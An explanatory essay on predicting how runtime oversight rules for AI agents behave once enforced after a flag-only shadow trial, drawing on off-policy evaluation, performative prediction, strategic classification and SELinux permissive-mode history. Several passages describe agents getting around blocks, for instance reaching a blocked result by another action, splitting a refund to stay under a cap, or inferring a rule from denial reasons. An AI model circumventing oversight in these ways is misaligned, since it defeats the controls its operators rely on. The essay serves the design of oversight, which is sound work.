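R(τ) = c(τ) × a(τ) + (1 − c(τ)) × h(τ)

Here c is the share of drafts the rule accepts, a is the share of those that are correct, and h is the share of the remaining cases that the reviewer gets right. If c is 70%, a is 95% and h is 90%, then 93.5% of replies are correct.

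The log supplies c and a, but h has to be measured or assumed. Chatrath and colleagues add that h may change with the threshold, because the threshold determines how hard the reviewed cases are. This is still the easy case, and it is the one they tested, on clinical audits.

A rule against deleting remote branches takes effect in the middle of a run. Under enforcement, the agent receives a denial with a reason and continues from there. In the shadow log, it received a success message instead, so its later actions might not match what it would have done after a denial. To find out what it would do, the owner has to enforce the rule or simulate enforcement.

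The log is reliable up to the first flagged action in each run. Unflagged actions go ahead in both modes, so if the agent doesn't know about the rule, its runs look the same until the first flag. The log can therefore predict how many runs will have at least one block, but not the total number of blocks. The share of runs with a flag may be large. If a rule flags 1% of actions, independently of one another, about 40% of 50-action runs contain a flag.

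To simulate the rest of a run after a denial, an owner can copy the run and its environment at the flagged action, return a denial in the copy, and let the agent continue. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for tool-using agents, creates branches this way. Each branch shares the original's history and environment snapshot and changes only the intervention, which might be a warning, a block or a request for approval. This gives a more controlled comparison than two separate runs with different histories. The method works for a code repository, which is easy to copy, but not for a customer who has received an email, because the customer's earlier state can't be restored.

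### Rules that judge whole sequences

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* argues that many violations consist of a sequence of actions. Reading a database and sending an email outside the company may each be harmless, but doing one after the other may leak data. A rule against such leaks has to take the agent's earlier actions into account. Blocking one action therefore changes both what the agent does next and the history used to evaluate it.

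One of the paper's example rules forbids access to personal data unless a check for such data appears earlier in the run. If an agent reads 40 customer records without running the check, the shadow log records 40 flags. Under enforcement, the first denial might prompt the agent to run the check, after which the rule would allow all 40 reads. The log would then have overstated the number of blocks by a factor of 40. For another example rule, whose score rises with the number of steps taken, the log can understate blocks, because retries after a block add steps and bring the run closer to the limit.

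Rules also affect one another. The paper combines the scores of all active rules into the probability that an action violates at least one of them:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₖ)

Ten rules that each return 0.05 give a combined score of 0.40, which may be enough to block an action that no single rule would have blocked. Moving one of the ten from shadow mode to enforcement also changes the paths that the other nine evaluate. This effect can cross between agents when a rule keeps two departments' data apart, because that rule checks a shared record of what every agent has accessed.

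*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* recommends running new rules in flag-only mode and checking them against representative traces before enforcement. It also warns that constraints can lead agents to take paths nobody anticipated. Flag-only traces can't show those paths because nothing is blocked, so the recommended test can't fully predict how agents will behave under enforcement. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often agents take such paths.

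### A worked example with retries

Suppose a shadow log holds 100 flagged actions, of which 20 are harmful. An owner who reads the log literally expects enforcement to produce 100 blocks and prevent 20 harms. Now suppose that after each block the agent does one of three things:

- It retries the same action with probability 0.40, and the rule blocks it again.
- It reaches the same result through an action the rule does not flag, with probability 0.15.
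- It stops or asks the user, with probability 0.45.

Let b be the expected number of blocks for each action the agent first attempts. There is always one block, and 40% of the time the process starts over, so b = 1 + 0.40b and b = 1/0.60 ≈ 1.67. Let w be the probability that the agent eventually gets around the rule. Then w = 0.15 + 0.40w, so w = 0.25.

| | Literal reading of the log | Expected under enforcement |
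|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 100 | about 167 |
| Harms prevented | 20 | 15 |
| Harms reached another way | 0 | 5 |
| Acceptable actions stopped for good | 80 | 60 |
| Acceptable results reached another way | 0 | 20 |

The workarounds let the agent complete 20 acceptable tasks that the rule wrongly blocked, but they also let a quarter of the harms through.

Precision stays at 20% in this example only because agents retry harmful and acceptable actions equally often. If they retried 10% of blocked harmful actions and 50% of blocked acceptable ones, there would be about 182 blocks and only 12% would be correct, even though the rule and its decision on any given action would not change.

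These numbers also raise the best threshold for blocking. With 10 minutes lost to a wrong block and 2,000 to a missed harm, the threshold under the earlier formula was a 0.5% chance of harm. That calculation assumed that a correct block always prevents the harm. If a quarter of the harms get through anyway and each wrongly blocked action leads to an average of 1.67 blocks, at 10 minutes each, the threshold rises to about 1.1%.

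The example treats the 100 actions as unrelated and lets agents retry forever. A limit like Claude Code's, which stops the agent after three denials in a row, would reduce blocks to 156 and raise prevented harms to 15.8. Related actions can change the result much more. If 30 of the flagged deletions came from one misread request and the agent stopped at the first denial, a single block would prevent all 30.

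### Off-policy evaluation and overlap

The three probabilities in the example are invented, and a shadow log cannot provide real ones. The reason comes from off-policy evaluation, the branch of statistics for estimating how well one policy would do from data collected under another. A policy is any procedure for choosing actions, and here the action is the oversight decision to allow or block. The logging policy always allows, and the target policy blocks whatever the rule flags.

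The standard method is inverse propensity weighting. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, write the estimate as:

R̂(π) = (1/n) × Σ [ π(yᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(yᵢ | xᵢ) ] × rᵢ

For each logged case i, xᵢ is the situation, yᵢ the decision taken and rᵢ the reward that followed. The weight is the target policy's probability of taking that decision divided by the logging policy's. The estimate is unbiased if, in every situation, the logging policy has some chance of taking any decision that the target policy might take. This condition is called full support, overlap or positivity.

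A shadow log violates this condition at every flagged action, because the logging policy always allows the action and the target policy never would. The entry's weight is therefore 0/1, and it drops out of the estimate. As a result, the estimate includes the harms the rule misses but not what follows a block. If bad outcomes count as negative rewards, a rule that blocks everything gets an estimate of zero, the best possible score. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes the same degenerate case, in which the estimate is always zero because the log holds only actions that the target policy would never take.

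More data does not help, because if the logging policy never takes an action in some state, no number of runs can identify the reward that would follow, as *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) points out. This result does not depend on how the agent works, so it applies to language-model agents. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) notes that logging policies that never take some actions in some states are common in practice. A rule in shadow mode is an extreme example because it never blocks.

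Sachdeva and colleagues examine three ways to work with such data:

- **Allow only decisions that the log supports.** For a shadow log, this leaves only rules that never block.
- **Fill in the missing rewards with a prediction.** The literal forecast of 100 blocks and 20 prevented harms does this without saying so, because it assumes that a block always ends the matter.
- **Consider only policies that rarely take unsupported decisions.** This favours rules that block little, which limits how wrong the estimate can be.

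The third is the most useful here, but Sachdeva and colleagues analyse single decisions. In a run of many steps, a block can affect every later step, so the owner should look at the share of runs with a block rather than the share of actions blocked. In the earlier illustration, those shares were 40% and 1%.

*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) replaces the single estimate with bounds, assuming that outcomes vary smoothly between similar cases. This could help an owner who widens a rule already in force, since the log would include blocks of similar actions. If the log has no blocks, there are no similar blocked actions to compare, and the bounds on prevented harms in the example would remain 0 and 20.

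The direct solution is to block at random. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) randomly choose whether to intervene at each eligible point in a run, for example by reviewing a proposed tool call. In their experiments, they intervened with probability one half. Their method uses only the record of each run, the random assignments and the final result. It requires neither a model of the agent's behavior nor access to its internals.

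With such data, the average effect of one intervention is easy to estimate as long as later ones stay random, but the effect of a complete rule is harder to estimate because the rule fixes the decision at every point. If a run has ten such points, only one random run in 1,024 will match the rule throughout. Sawarni and colleagues instead use a statistical model of how each intervention changes the outcome, so their estimate depends on that model being right. They also warn that adding up the effects of single interventions does not generally give the effect of the rule, because each intervention changes which later ones come up.

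### Errors that compound over a run

Research on imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded behaviour, shows how large the gap between logged and live error rates can become. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) includes a test in a car-racing game. A program that copies an expert driver learns from the stretches of road the expert sees. After one bad turn, it may face a verge that never appears in the recordings, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

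Suppose the program errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, and a run has T steps. If errors had no effect on later steps, the expected number of errors would be Tε. When errors do affect later steps, Ross and colleagues cite a bound of T²ε on the extra cost, with the cost of each step between 0 and 1. The bound contains T² because an error can come at any of T steps and affect up to T steps after it. For ε = 0.1% and T = 50, Tε is 0.05 and T²ε is 2.5. The bound is tight up to a constant factor. In one sequence-prediction problem they cite, where each prediction depends on the one before, the expected number of mistakes at these values is about 1.2, or about 25 times Tε.

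An oversight rule tuned on a shadow log has a similar problem. Its error rates describe the situations agents reach when nothing is blocked, and enforcement leads agents into different ones. Unlike the copying program, which reaches unfamiliar situations only when it makes a mistake, the rule changes the run every time it blocks an action, even when the block is correct.

The size of the effect depends on how easily mistakes can be recovered from. Ross and colleagues write u for the most that a single wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. A policy with error rate ε in the situations it produces costs at most uTε more than the expert. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows linearly with T. Coding agents often recover from a wrong denial, so the quadratic figure should be read as a worst case rather than a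 forecast.

Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recorded runs.
2. Run that policy and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of them.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat.

Applying DAgger to an oversight rule means enforcing the rule on a small scale, having reviewers label what agents do after blocks, adding those labels to the shadow log, and tuning again. DAgger can also let the expert choose some of the actions during data collection, which corresponds to enforcing only some of the rule's decisions at first.

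The formal guarantee is harder to transfer than the procedure. The guarantee requires a strongly convex loss function, which the instructions to a language-model classifier do not have, and an expert who can label any situation correctly. Reviewers can judge a blocked action from its context, but they cannot check that judgment against the action's outcome.

### Stable rules and optimal rules

Besides changing what happens within a run, enforcement can change which runs take place, because users learn what the rule allows and change their requests. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models that change the data they are meant to predict. For example, a bank that judges an applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate and so make default more likely.

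They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when a model with parameters θ is in use, and ℓ(Z; θ) for that model's loss on a case Z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it produces itself:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ) for Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that the deployed model produces. An owner who retunes a rule on each new log until nothing is left to change has a stable rule, which may not be the optimal one.

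The table below uses invented numbers to show how this can happen. It gives the weekly hours lost to wrong blocks and missed harms for a lenient and a strict rule, each scored on three logs.

| Log recorded under | Cost of lenient rule | Cost of strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | 11 | 13 |
| Lenient rule enforced | 10 | 12 |
| Strict rule enforced | 9 | 6 |

The owner promotes the lenient rule based on the shadow log. The lenient rule also does better on the next log, so the owner has no reason to switch, and 10 hours are lost. Only 6 would be lost under the strict rule, because users would learn to name the branches they want deleted, which would prevent most of the wrong blocks. Replaying the first two logs could not show this change in users' behaviour.

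The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that, in general, neither stability nor optimality implies the other. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the stable model can be arbitrarily worse than the optimal one.

There may also be no stable model. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is always 1 when the model's prediction is below one half and always 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and predicting 0 forever. Something similar could happen to a rule against exporting customer data. Once the rule is enforced, users stop asking for exports, so the remaining flags are all false positives. The owner then turns the rule off, and users start asking again.

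Perdomo and colleagues also prove conditions under which repeated retraining converges to a stable model. The distribution map must be ε-sensitive, meaning that a change of size d in the parameters moves the data by at most ε × d. The loss must be smooth with constant β and strongly convex with constant γ. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance by a factor of at least 1,000. If it is 1 or more, retraining may never converge.

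Oversight rules rarely meet these conditions. Changing one word in a written rule can reverse most of its decisions, so there is no natural measure of a small change. A numerical threshold has such a measure, but counts of wrong blocks and misses jump as the threshold moves, so the loss is not smooth. The theory also requires a given rule to produce the same data whenever it is in use, which it won't if users remember last month's denials or the agent's model has changed since. Stable rules can still differ from optimal ones, but repeated tuning is no longer guaranteed to reach a stable rule.

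### When someone adapts to the rule on purpose

Strategic classification is the special case in which people change their behaviour to get a better decision. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f, which returns 1 for accept and −1 for reject. Contestant has true features x, can change them to y at a cost c(x, y), and picks the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y). Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so Contestant makes a change only if it costs less than 2.

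Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books at home, which predicts success until parents start buying books. If the right cut-off is 100 books and any family can afford up to 20 more, the school can publish a cut-off of 120. Families with 100 or more will buy enough to reach it, and those with fewer will not. The paper gives efficient, nearly optimal methods for costs with a simple structure like this, and shows that the problem is computationally intractable for costs in general.

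Moving the threshold works only when it is hard for the agent to change its actions to stay under it. If a rule caps refunds at $1,000, an agent can easily split a $2,000 refund into two, and lowering the cap to $800 would only lead it to issue three. The owner needs a rule on something the agent can't change without giving up the result, such as the total refunded to one customer. Hardt and colleagues make a similar point about spam, noting that a spammer who removes the malware link from a message defeats the message's purpose.

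A shadow log doesn't show how agents would adapt to a rule, because a rule that blocks nothing gives nobody a reason to adapt. Enforcement also reveals the rule. Hardt and colleagues argue that keeping a classifier secret is not a robust protection, since outsiders can often work out the classifier from its decisions. An agent that receives a reason with every denial can work out the rule faster.

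The original model assumes that Jury knows the cost of every change, that Contestant knows the classifier and responds perfectly, and that they play once. Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017), the learner knows neither the costs nor the true features. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) allows for agents that return and plan ahead. Such planning matters when users know about a shadow trial, because a user who wants a lenient rule has a reason to avoid doubtful requests until the trial ends. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that even a locally best rule can be computationally hard to find.

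Language-model agents only partly fit the model. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* assumes that agents do not model the oversight layer and plan around it, but calls the assumption fragile for an agent with long-term memory, access to its own scores and a task that conflicts with the rules. Even without such planning, an agent may get past a rule simply by trying another command after an error. Such an agent won't search for the easiest way around the rule as Contestant does, so the theory is more useful for identifying which rules are easy to evade than for predicting how often agents will evade them.

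### Outcomes that enforcement hides

Enforcement changes the log as well as the agent's activity. *The Selective Labels Problem* introduces the difficulty with bail decisions, where a court cannot learn whether a defendant would fail to return unless the judge releases that defendant. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same difficulty with small loans. A stricter lending system was easy to test on past data because the loans it would have refused had repayment records, but a more generous system was not, because nobody had made the additional loans.

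In shadow mode the rule blocks nothing, much as if a lender approved every loan. Reviewers can therefore see the outcomes of actions the rule would have blocked, as far as those outcomes ever come to light. Under enforcement those actions no longer happen, so reviewers lose their outcomes but can see what happens after a block, which a shadow-mode log can't show.

| | What happens if the action runs | What happens after a block |
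|---|---|---|
| **Shadow mode** | visible for all actions | never visible |
| **Enforcement** | visible for unflagged actions only | visible for flagged actions |

Once a rule is enforced, its owner can still use the log to find missed harms and tighten the rule, but has little evidence for loosening it. Suppose the rule has blocked 500 actions and a new version would allow 200 of them. Without further evidence, any number of those 200 could be harmful. The old shadow log is worth keeping because it may contain outcomes for similar actions. Letting through a small random share of flagged actions would provide new outcomes.

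The problem gets worse if the owner retrains a classifier on the enforcement log. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which every loan applicant would repay, but the model accepts only one type, who make up a tenth of applicants. After retraining on that tenth, the model moves to the most extreme setting available and predicts as confidently as it can that the rest would default. The applicants' behaviour never changes, so the error comes entirely from the missing labels for those the model rejected.

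The proposed remedy is to set upper and lower limits on the probability of each missing label and train against the worst case within them. This bounds how far the resulting model can be from the one that complete labels would give, and the bound is tighter when fewer labels are missing and the limits are narrower. In a simulated lending system, the method's results came close to those of training with every label. For an oversight rule, the shadow log is a natural source for the limits.

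Two assumptions in this literature fail for agents. D'Amour's account assumes that the outcome of a refused loan is known, so only approved loans need watching, and that the decision on one case does not affect another. But a blocked agent may reach the same result by another route, and an early block changes later calls in the session. An owner who treats each session as a single case no longer has to account for calls affecting one another within it, but still can't assume they know the outcome of a block.

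### Shifts that would have happened anyway

Activity also changes for reasons unrelated to the rule. A company may upgrade the agent's model, add tools, or give the agent to a new department. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* also describes gradual drift, in which every step stays within tolerance while the total deviation grows. The two kinds of shift require different evidence.

| Source of the shift | Caused by enforcement? | Can a shadow log show it? |
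|---|---|---|
| New model, tool, task or group of users | no | yes, once it reaches logged traffic |
| Gradual drift in agents' behaviour | no | yes, by comparing older and newer entries |
| Retries, workarounds and abandoned tasks | yes | no |
| Users, or agents with memory, adapting between runs | yes | no |
| Attackers learning the rule from its denials | yes | no |
| Other rules judging changed sequences | yes | no |

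A longer shadow period therefore helps only with the first two rows, and even there old entries can be hard to reuse. In principle, an owner could reweight old runs to resemble those of a new model, but they would need the probability that each model would have taken each action. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) treats those probabilities as unavailable for logged agents, because the runs may come from a mixture of models, prompts and versions. It instead trains a simulator on the logged runs, which keeps its predictions close to what the log contains. A shadow log would give such a simulator no examples of blocked actions. A new tool creates a separate overlap problem, because no logged run could have used it.

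To separate changes caused by enforcement from changes that would have happened anyway, the owner can enforce the rule in a random half of sessions and leave the other half in shadow mode over the same weeks. Suppose the rule flagged 5 of every 1,000 actions before enforcement, and afterwards flags 12 in the enforced half and 8 in the shadow half. Enforcement accounts for 4 of the 7 additional flags per 1,000 actions, and the other 3 would have occurred without it. A before-and-after comparison would attribute all 7 to enforcement. This method works only if the halves do not influence each other. If the same people use agents in both, a denial in one session may change what they ask for in the next, and the estimated effect of enforcement will be wrong.

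## Experience with permissive-mode access control

Administrators of Linux servers and makers of Android phones were tuning rules from logs long before AI agents existed. Many of them used SELinux (Security-Enhanced Linux), an access-control system built into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. SELinux attaches a label to every process and to every file, directory, device or network socket. The label on a process is its domain, and the label on an object is its type. A policy consists mainly of rules such as this one, which lets processes in the domain `app` open and read files of the type `app_data_file`:

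`allow app app_data_file:file {open read}`

SELinux refuses any access that no rule allows. It runs after Linux's ordinary file permissions, so it checks only the accesses that those permissions allow.

SELinux has two working modes. In enforcing mode, the default in SUSE's current enterprise Linux, the kernel blocks forbidden accesses. In permissive mode, it logs the denial but allows the access. An administrator can also make a single domain permissive while the rest of the system stays in enforcing mode. According to Red Hat's *Fixing Problems*, people writing a policy for a new program once had to make the whole machine permissive, which left every other program unconfined too. The system-wide and single-domain options match the engine-wide and single-policy switches in Amazon's agent platform.

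Log entries look much the same in permissive and enforcing modes. Red Hat gives the example of a web server that tries to reach a file labelled for a file-sharing service. The kernel logs "denied" whether or not it blocks the access. Only the accompanying system-call record differs, with `success=no` in enforcing mode and `success=yes` in a permissive domain.

### From one denial to one rule

A tool called audit2allow reads logged denials and generates the rules that would have allowed them. Red Hat's *Allowing Access* demonstrates it on certwatch, a program that checks when security certificates expire. The main fields of the logged denial are:

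| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | `write` | what the program tried to do |
| Program | `certwatch` | the command that ran |
| Name | `cache` | the directory it tried to write to |
| Source label | `certwatch_t` | the program's domain |
| Target label | `var_t` | the directory's type |
| Class | `dir` | the kind of object |

From this entry, audit2allow generates one line:

`allow certwatch_t var_t:dir write;`

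The rule omits the name `cache` and lets certwatch write to every directory labeled `var_t`, a general label for data under `/var`, where Linux programs keep caches, queues and databases. Red Hat warns that such modules "may allow more access than required" and tells readers not to use the example in production.

A new rule is often the wrong remedy. Red Hat advises administrators to look first for a wrong label, and then for a configuration change made without updating SELinux to match. In the web server example, a diagnostic tool gives a confidence of 92.2 to a wrong label on the file, 7.83 to a file that should carry a public label, and 1.41 to a web server that needs the access. Only the last of these explanations calls for a new allow rule, but audit2allow would produce one in all three cases.

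A tool that generates rules from logged denials would also generate a rule allowing an attack, because a denial looks the same whether the program is doing its job, has a bug or is under an intruder's control. CentOS's *Minor Customizations of the Existing Policy* cautions that generating a rule "does not make it a good or secure rule". Its example is a program that tries to write to `/etc/passwd`, the file that lists a machine's user accounts. The Android Open Source Project's *Validate SELinux* gives a worse example, in which the rule suggested after a denial would let a phone's storage service write to kernel memory. The project notes that sometimes the right response is to fix the program instead of changing the policy.

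In a CentOS example, careful review reduces 11 generated rules to seven. An administrator has replaced the standard logging program, and audit2allow generates the 11 rules from the resulting denials. Two of them would let the new program create and delete files throughout the part of the disk that holds installed software. Correcting the label on a log directory makes these two unnecessary, and one standard macro replaces three others.

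Without that review, unnecessary permissions accumulate. In *Write SELinux policy*, the Android Open Source Project expects a phone maker's own additions to make up 5–10% of the policy on a device. On two devices they made up 50% and 40%. After a security audit, a rewrite removed much of this with no loss of functionality. The project attributes nearly all of the reduction to unnecessary permissions, many of them probably audit2allow rules added indiscriminately. Nobody would have noticed these from the devices' behaviour, because an unnecessary permission breaks nothing and generates no denials.

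The owner of an agent's oversight rule can make the same mistake by adding an exception for every frequent flag. The exception for deleting branches that the agent created and merged is safe because those conditions are what made the deletions acceptable. An exception for "branch deletions by this agent" would clear the same entries from the log but also permit harmful deletions.

### How a permissive log differs from an enforcing one

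In permissive mode, a program can continue after an action the policy would deny, so the log can also show later denials. To read a file, for example, a program normally searches the directory, opens the file and then reads it. If the policy allows none of these steps, enforcing mode stops the program at the search and logs one denial, while permissive mode lets all three steps proceed and can log all three denials. The Android project recommends permissive mode for early development partly because an enforced denial can hide later ones. An administrator who works only in enforcing mode has to add a rule, try again, find the next denial and repeat.

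The extra entries can also mislead. The Fedora Project, which develops a widely used Linux distribution, points out that many of them would never have appeared under enforcement. If the program should not be accessing that directory, blocking the search is enough, because the later accesses would then not happen.

Permissive mode also tends to log a repeated denial only once. In *Typo in section 4.5*, Trieger (2020) reported that a sentence in Red Hat's manual describing this behavior was a mistake. Another participant, Petr Lautrbach, replied with a test in which he ran the same forbidden command three times in each mode. The log held six denials from enforcing mode and one from permissive mode. This happens because SELinux caches its decisions, as Red Hat's *Troubleshooting* describes. After logging a denial in permissive mode, the kernel stores the access as granted, so later attempts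 aren't logged until something clears the cache.

Suppose a program tries to read one file in a forbidden directory every hour for a day, and the cache stays intact. The two logs would hold:

| Denied step | Enforcing mode | Permissive mode |
|---|---|---|
| Search the directory | 24 | 1 |
| Open the file | 0 | 1 |
| Read the file | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **24** | **3** |

A permissive-mode log has more kinds of denial but fewer entries than an enforcing-mode log. It is useful for listing the accesses a policy would affect, but not for estimating how often each would fail. An owner who wants to estimate precision or the number of blocks from an agent's shadow log should therefore check that the software logs every decision, including repeats.

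Some denials leave no entry in either mode. Programs and their libraries often probe for more access than they need, and policy writers silence the harmless denials with `dontaudit` rules. Red Hat documents a command that turns these rules off, but the log then fills with denials that the administrator should not turn into permissions. Srivastava and Walsh write in the manual page *audit2allow* that if a program can handle a denial, it may be better to stop logging it than to allow the access. Android also limits the rate of denial messages once a phone has started, so a tester who wants to see every denial has to remove the limit.

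A permissive log leaves out fallback behaviour. Fedora notes that expected denials usually just cause a program to take a different path through its code. In permissive mode the access succeeds, so the program never takes that path. If the fallback needs a permission that the policy lacks, the problem appears only after the switch to enforcement. An agent's shadow log is unreliable for a similar reason, but blocking an agent's actions changes its run more, and less predictably. Fedora prefers denial reports from enforcing mode and uses permissive mode as a supplement, to find the denials that enforcement hides.

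### Android's move to enforcement

The largest staged move of SELinux from permissive mode to enforcement was on Android. The early dates come from a 2014 presentation by Stephen Smalley, who led the work. The first public code appeared in January 2012. Android 4.3, released in July 2013, was the first official release to include SELinux, which ran in permissive mode. Android 4.4 began enforcement that October. According to the Android Open Source Project, it enforced the policy on only a few crucial domains: the services that install apps, manage the network, manage storage and launch app processes. Android 5.0, released in late 2014, extended enforcement to every domain, more than 60 in total.

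Android introduced enforcement in stages and tightened its security policy over several releases. *Automatic Generation, Refinement and Analysis of Security Policies* (Wang, 2016) describes the policy in Android 4.3 as very permissive and the one in 4.4 as still very permissive despite enforcement. Android 6.0 and 7.0 tightened it further. Google could therefore start by enforcing rules that were unlikely to break anything and tighten them later, but the early enforced versions gave limited protection.

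The Android project gives phone makers much less time, and considers two weeks a reasonable period for a new device to spend wholly in permissive mode. After that, the maker should fix most of the denials, switch to enforcement and handle the rest as bugs. A service still under heavy development can stay permissive for a while with the rest of the device enforcing. The project wants enforcement to start early enough for the maker's own staff to use the phones with the policy in force, because starting late often leads to a buggy product. It also says it is unsafe to grant permissions based only on observed denials, and asks makers to use the permissive period for a security audit.

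Two weeks is short compared with the periods calculated earlier for rare harms, but a phone maker uses the time to find which legitimate functions the policy would break, and testers can trigger most of those functions deliberately. If the logs stay quiet for two weeks, that is very little evidence about how many attacks the policy would miss.

### Refining a policy from phones in use

*EASEAndroid* (Wang, Enck and colleagues, 2015) describes an attempt to automate turning logs into rules for a policy already running on customers' phones. The researchers used 1.3 million logs produced in 2014 by Samsung devices running Android 4.3. These logs contained more than 14 million denied accesses. After removing duplicates and generalising details such as process numbers, the researchers had 3,530 access patterns, each made up of a program, an object, a permission and the labels involved.

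The phones ran the policy in enforcing mode, although owners or attackers who had gained full control of some phones may have switched them to permissive mode. The study therefore tests how well people can separate good accesses from bad ones in a denial log, not whether a permissive log predicts what happens under enforcement.

EASEAndroid began with the existing policy, which had 5,094 allow rules and 59 rules listing accesses that must never be allowed, and with 17 access patterns from nine known attack tools. It then classified new patterns in three ways:

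- **By neighbours.** If most of the programs that share a new pattern are known attack tools, the pattern is probably malicious. The same works for a new program that repeats known patterns.
- **By distance from existing rules.** A pattern that differs from an allow rule only in a closely related permission is probably benign, and one close to a "never allow" rule is probably malicious.
- **By timing.** A pattern that usually occurs within ten minutes of known malicious ones is probably part of the same attack.

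The system added its conclusions to its knowledge base and repeated the process. Any one method could classify a pattern under strict thresholds, but under looser thresholds at least two methods had to agree and the third could not contradict them. Analysts were meant to check these results.

Wang compared the classifications with a later policy written by the vendor's analysts, and consulted experienced analysts as well:

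| Result | Patterns |
|---|---|
| Correctly classed as malicious | 2,182 |
| Correctly classed as benign | 336 |
| Benign but classed as malicious | 72 |
| Malicious but classed as benign | 34 |
| Left unclassified | 906 |

At least 2,216 of the 3,530 patterns were malicious, and running audit2allow over the whole log would have permitted all of them. The proportion was high partly because the policy was already in use and allowed most normal activity, which left attacks over-represented among the denials. Similarly, as the owner of an oversight rule adds good exceptions, the remaining flags may become more likely to be real, which would make it more dangerous to approve them out of habit.

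EASEAndroid did far better than that, but 34 of the 370 patterns it classed as benign were malicious, or about 9%. Stricter thresholds reduced these errors and left more work for people:

| Threshold | Left unclassified | Wrong among those classed malicious | Wrong among those classed benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 8.8% | 37.0% | 41.4% |
| 75% | 23.4% | 8.7% | 11.1% |
| 85% | 25.7% | 3.2% | 9.2% |
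| 95% | 37.7% | 2.7% | 0% |

Moving from 85% to 95% removed all the wrongly permitted patterns but left another eighth of the total undecided. This is probably a good tradeoff for a system that writes permissions, since an undecided access stays blocked.

Errors also spread from one round of analysis to the next. The analysis of the first two months' logs misclassified only four benign patterns as malicious. With those four labels included as established knowledge, later rounds misclassified more patterns, and by December there were 72. An owner who lets a model label an agent's log and then feeds the labels back into the rule runs the same risk, unless people check a sample of the labels in each round.

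The correctly classified patterns became 51 new allow rules and 280 new "never allow" rules. In one case, several system programs needed to read time-zone files that carried the default label for everything under `/data`. A rule from audit2allow would have given them access to all of `/data`. EASEAndroid gave the time-zone files their own label and permitted only reading those. The analysts' later policy also allowed everything that the 51 allow rules permitted. This agreement is reassuring, but it comes from a single vendor whose analysts may have missed the same problems as the system. Only 52 of the 280 "never allow" rules appeared in the later policy, and the others needed further investigation.

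Wang points out that the log records only what the current policy denies, so an attack that uses an overly broad allow rule does not appear in it. The remedy is to have SELinux log the accesses that doubtful rules allow. Wang also describes how an attacker could poison the timing method by triggering harmless accesses just before an attack, so that the two seem related.

Wang built a second system, SPOKE, to find permissions that are already too broad, using functional tests instead of denials. It ran 665 tests of a vendor's security features and recorded the accesses those features used. The tests at least partly supported 1,036 of the 1,356 related policy rules. Among the other 320, SPOKE found 210 overly permissive access patterns, which the vendor's engineers confirmed, including one connected to a well-known flaw in Android's media software. A rule the tests don't support may still be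 necessary if the tests are incomplete, so someone has to review each one. A comparable check for agents would run a set of legitimate tasks and list the exceptions in the oversight rule that none of the tasks needed.

### Mining rules from sparse logs

Related research derives a whole policy from records of who accessed what. Xu and Stoller (2014), in *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs*, presented what they believed was the first algorithm to do this for rules based on attributes, such as a user's job or department. They recognised that a log understates the permissions people hold, because nobody uses every permission during the period it covers.

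*Mining ABAC Rules from Sparse Logs* (Cotrini, Weghorn and Basin, 2018) focuses on logs where this problem is severe. *Preventing privilege abuse using policy analysis and policy mining* (Cotrini Jimenez, 2019) gives a fuller account. A log is sparse if it contains requests for less than 10% of all possible combinations of a user and a permission. Three real logs, one from the university ETH Zurich and two from Amazon, were sparse, and the existing policies had authorised more than 95% of the requests in them.

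The thesis illustrates the difficulty with one permission in a small organisation. Twelve of its 16 French staff have used the permission, including all the French engineers, managers and secretaries. None of the four French technicians has ever asked for it. Of the 12 engineers in both countries, eight have used it. A mining algorithm might consider two rules, "allow French staff" and "allow engineers". The usual measure of quality is confidence:

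Conf(r) = authorised requests that rule r covers / all possible requests that r covers

The French rule has the higher confidence, at 12/16 (0.75) compared with 8/12 (0.67) for the engineer rule, but it gives four technicians access that nothing in the log supports.

Cotrini and colleagues' algorithm, Rhapsody, uses a measure called reliability. It computes the confidence of the rule and of every narrower version of it that still covers at least T requests, and takes the lowest:

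Rel_T(r) = min Conf(r and r′), over all added conditions r′ that leave at least T requests

With T = 4, the French rule scores 0 because of the technicians. The engineer rule scores 0.5 because half of the American engineers have used the permission. Rhapsody then keeps the rules whose reliability exceeds a chosen limit and which cover no request denied in the log. The same calculation can expose a bad exception in an agent's oversight rule. An exception for deletions in test folders might look well supported overall, even though every supporting case involved temporary files and none involved a database.

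The second contribution is about how to test a mined policy. Ordinary cross-validation mines the policy from one part of the log and checks it on the rest. This can't penalise the French rule, because no technician appears in either part. It also reveals little about abuse, because such logs contain few denied requests, and most of those are honest mistakes.

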